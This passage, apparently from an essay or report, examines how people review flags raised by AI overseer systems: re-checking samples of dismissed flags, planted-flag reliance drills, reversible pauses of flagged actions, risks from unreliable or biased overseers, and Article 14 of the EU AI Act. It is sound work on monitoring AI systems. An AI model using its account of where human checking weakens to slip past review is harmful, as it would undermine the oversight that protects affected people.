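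The case for requiring a reason for each dismissal is weaker. Friction has mostly reduced over-reliance, and a rule that makes dismissing harder than accepting could lead busy staff to accept false flags. Asking for a short reason for both acceptances and dismissals would be fairer. The reasons may mainly benefit the overseer's developers, who would learn, for instance, that reviewers keep finding nothing at the marked location. Written reasons can still be wrong, as when a developer defends a mistake as intentional.

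### Measuring what reviewers dismiss

Re-examining a random sample of dismissed flags gives an estimate of the share that were real. If that share exceeds C/L, the threshold for checking a flag, reviewers would have done better to check all the dismissed flags than to dismiss them.

The sample has to be large if real flags are rare. At the 4% rate found in the British screening study, 100 re-examined flags would include about four real ones, and the chance of including none would be less than 2%. If one dismissed flag in 1,000 is real, a reviewer would have to re-examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. So when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a check, finding no real flags in a sample of 100 is weak evidence that the rest can be safely dismissed.

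The second reviewer should not know the first decision. The sample should include some accepted flags, to measure over-reliance too, and items the overseer did not flag, to show what it misses.

Planting flags known to be correct gives an answer sooner. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for over-reliance, in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI's advice and sees whether staff notice. They compare it to the fake scam emails companies send their own employees. They also warn that people might overcorrect and become under-reliant, that staff may grow anxious about being tricked, and that some settings, such as nuclear command, are too dangerous for live drills.

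Planted true flags carry the opposite risk, that reviewers will come to trust the overseer too much. If 10 of 1,000 flags are true and the employer adds 20 planted true ones, the overseer's apparent precision rises from 1% to about 3%. Mixing in planted false flags and explaining the exercise afterwards should reduce this risk. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who dismisses 6 of 20 planted true flags has an observed miss rate of 30%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

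### Pausing before a person agrees

A reversible pause is a limited form of the arrangement in which either the human or the AI may act. The overseer holds a payment or stops another AI system's action, and a person then decides whether to let it continue. If H is the harm that a real problem would do before anyone looked at it, and D is the cost of the delay, a pause is worthwhile when

pH > D

If H is $1,000 and D is $5, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flag is real exceeds 0.5%. This threshold rises in proportion to D, the cost of the delay.

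Pausing a flagged action gives a slow reviewer time to respond, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken dismissal, because dismissing the flag ends the pause. For the most serious flags, an employer could require a second person to agree before the action resumes. This takes more time on false alarms, so it makes sense only for a small share of flags.

### When the overseer is wrong

All these choices could do harm if the overseer is unreliable. In that case, people's freedom to dismiss its flags is a safeguard, and anything that makes them more likely to accept the flags weakens that safeguard.

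Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* that researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people check an AI system's output for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People were right 62.5% of the time alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. When the AI was wrong, assistance cut the share of errors they caught from 36.7% to 20.6%, but gains in the other cases offset this in the overall figures.

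In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how concerned they were about past intensive-care patients. They did 53–67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, but 96–120% worse with its most misleading ones. They misjudged cases that nurses working alone found easy. Highlighting relevant data alongside the predictions did not significantly change this.

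False warnings can also drive people away from good decisions. When the AI in the sepsis trial wrongly advised against good treatment plans, the share of clinicians who chose one of those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

A biased overseer's findings can appear to confirm its bias. Suppose two teams each submit 1,000 changes to a program, and each team's changes contain 20 faults. An overseer catches 18 of the first team's faults and 9 of the second's. If people look only at flagged items, the first team appears to make twice as many mistakes. People may also absorb the bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who were not warned learned the AI's systematic error and repeated it when they later worked alone. An overseer may inherit errors from its tools too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether language models that audit code rely too much on scanners' assurances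 that the code is safe.

The right amount of scepticism also depends on how readily a model guesses. Wolczynski and colleagues note that developers mostly optimise AI systems to answer every time, even when the answer is unlikely to be right, though some are now working on systems that decline to answer in such cases. An employer that replaces one model with another shouldn't assume the new one expresses uncertainty as often as the old one.

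Trust built on an overseer's good record may persist after its performance declines. Suppose a reviewer believes that 90% of an overseer's flags are real, as firmly as if she had seen the outcomes of 100 flags, and a faulty update then cuts the true share to 50%. In the payment example, blocking a flagged payment without checking it made sense only if more than 75% of flags were real. An ideal learner's estimate would fall below that threshold after about 60 flags. Someone who learns at half that speed, as participants did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, would need about 156. Either way, the reviewer would block dozens of sound payments in the meantime. If she never learns which flags were real, her estimate may not fall at all. *Interacting with fallible AI* found that people notice worse advice, but that their trust shifts only with long exposure or frequent errors.

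These objections apply most strongly when people can't check the output. The nurses received a prediction of risk, whereas a maintainer who gets code that triggers a fault can run it. Giving people evidence they can test protects them from a bad overseer and gives them a reason to accept a good one. It doesn't reveal problems the overseer misses, so someone still has to check a sample of unflagged items.

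### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

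The article also covers awareness of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", as quoted by Hunter and colleagues, but it has no matching clause about rejecting correct output. Morey and colleagues argue more broadly that the article calls for human oversight without examining how AI changes overseers' judgement.

The omission makes sense because the law aims to protect people from harmful AI decisions, and a person can't provide that protection without being able to overrule the AI. But the omission matters more when the AI system is the overseer, because overruling its warning may let the harm through. If a provider responds to Article 14 only by telling staff to be sceptical, they could wrongly dismiss more warnings, and the trials of general warnings give little reason to expect their judgement to improve.

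Whether an AI overseer counts as high-risk depends on its use, and one that checks a company's internal code may fall outside the article. The article requires that people understand the capacities and limits of the systems it covers, which gives providers a reason to report measured precision and test for both errors. Apart from the rule on biometric matches, it does not require human approval before every action, so it allows an automatic pause that a person can end.
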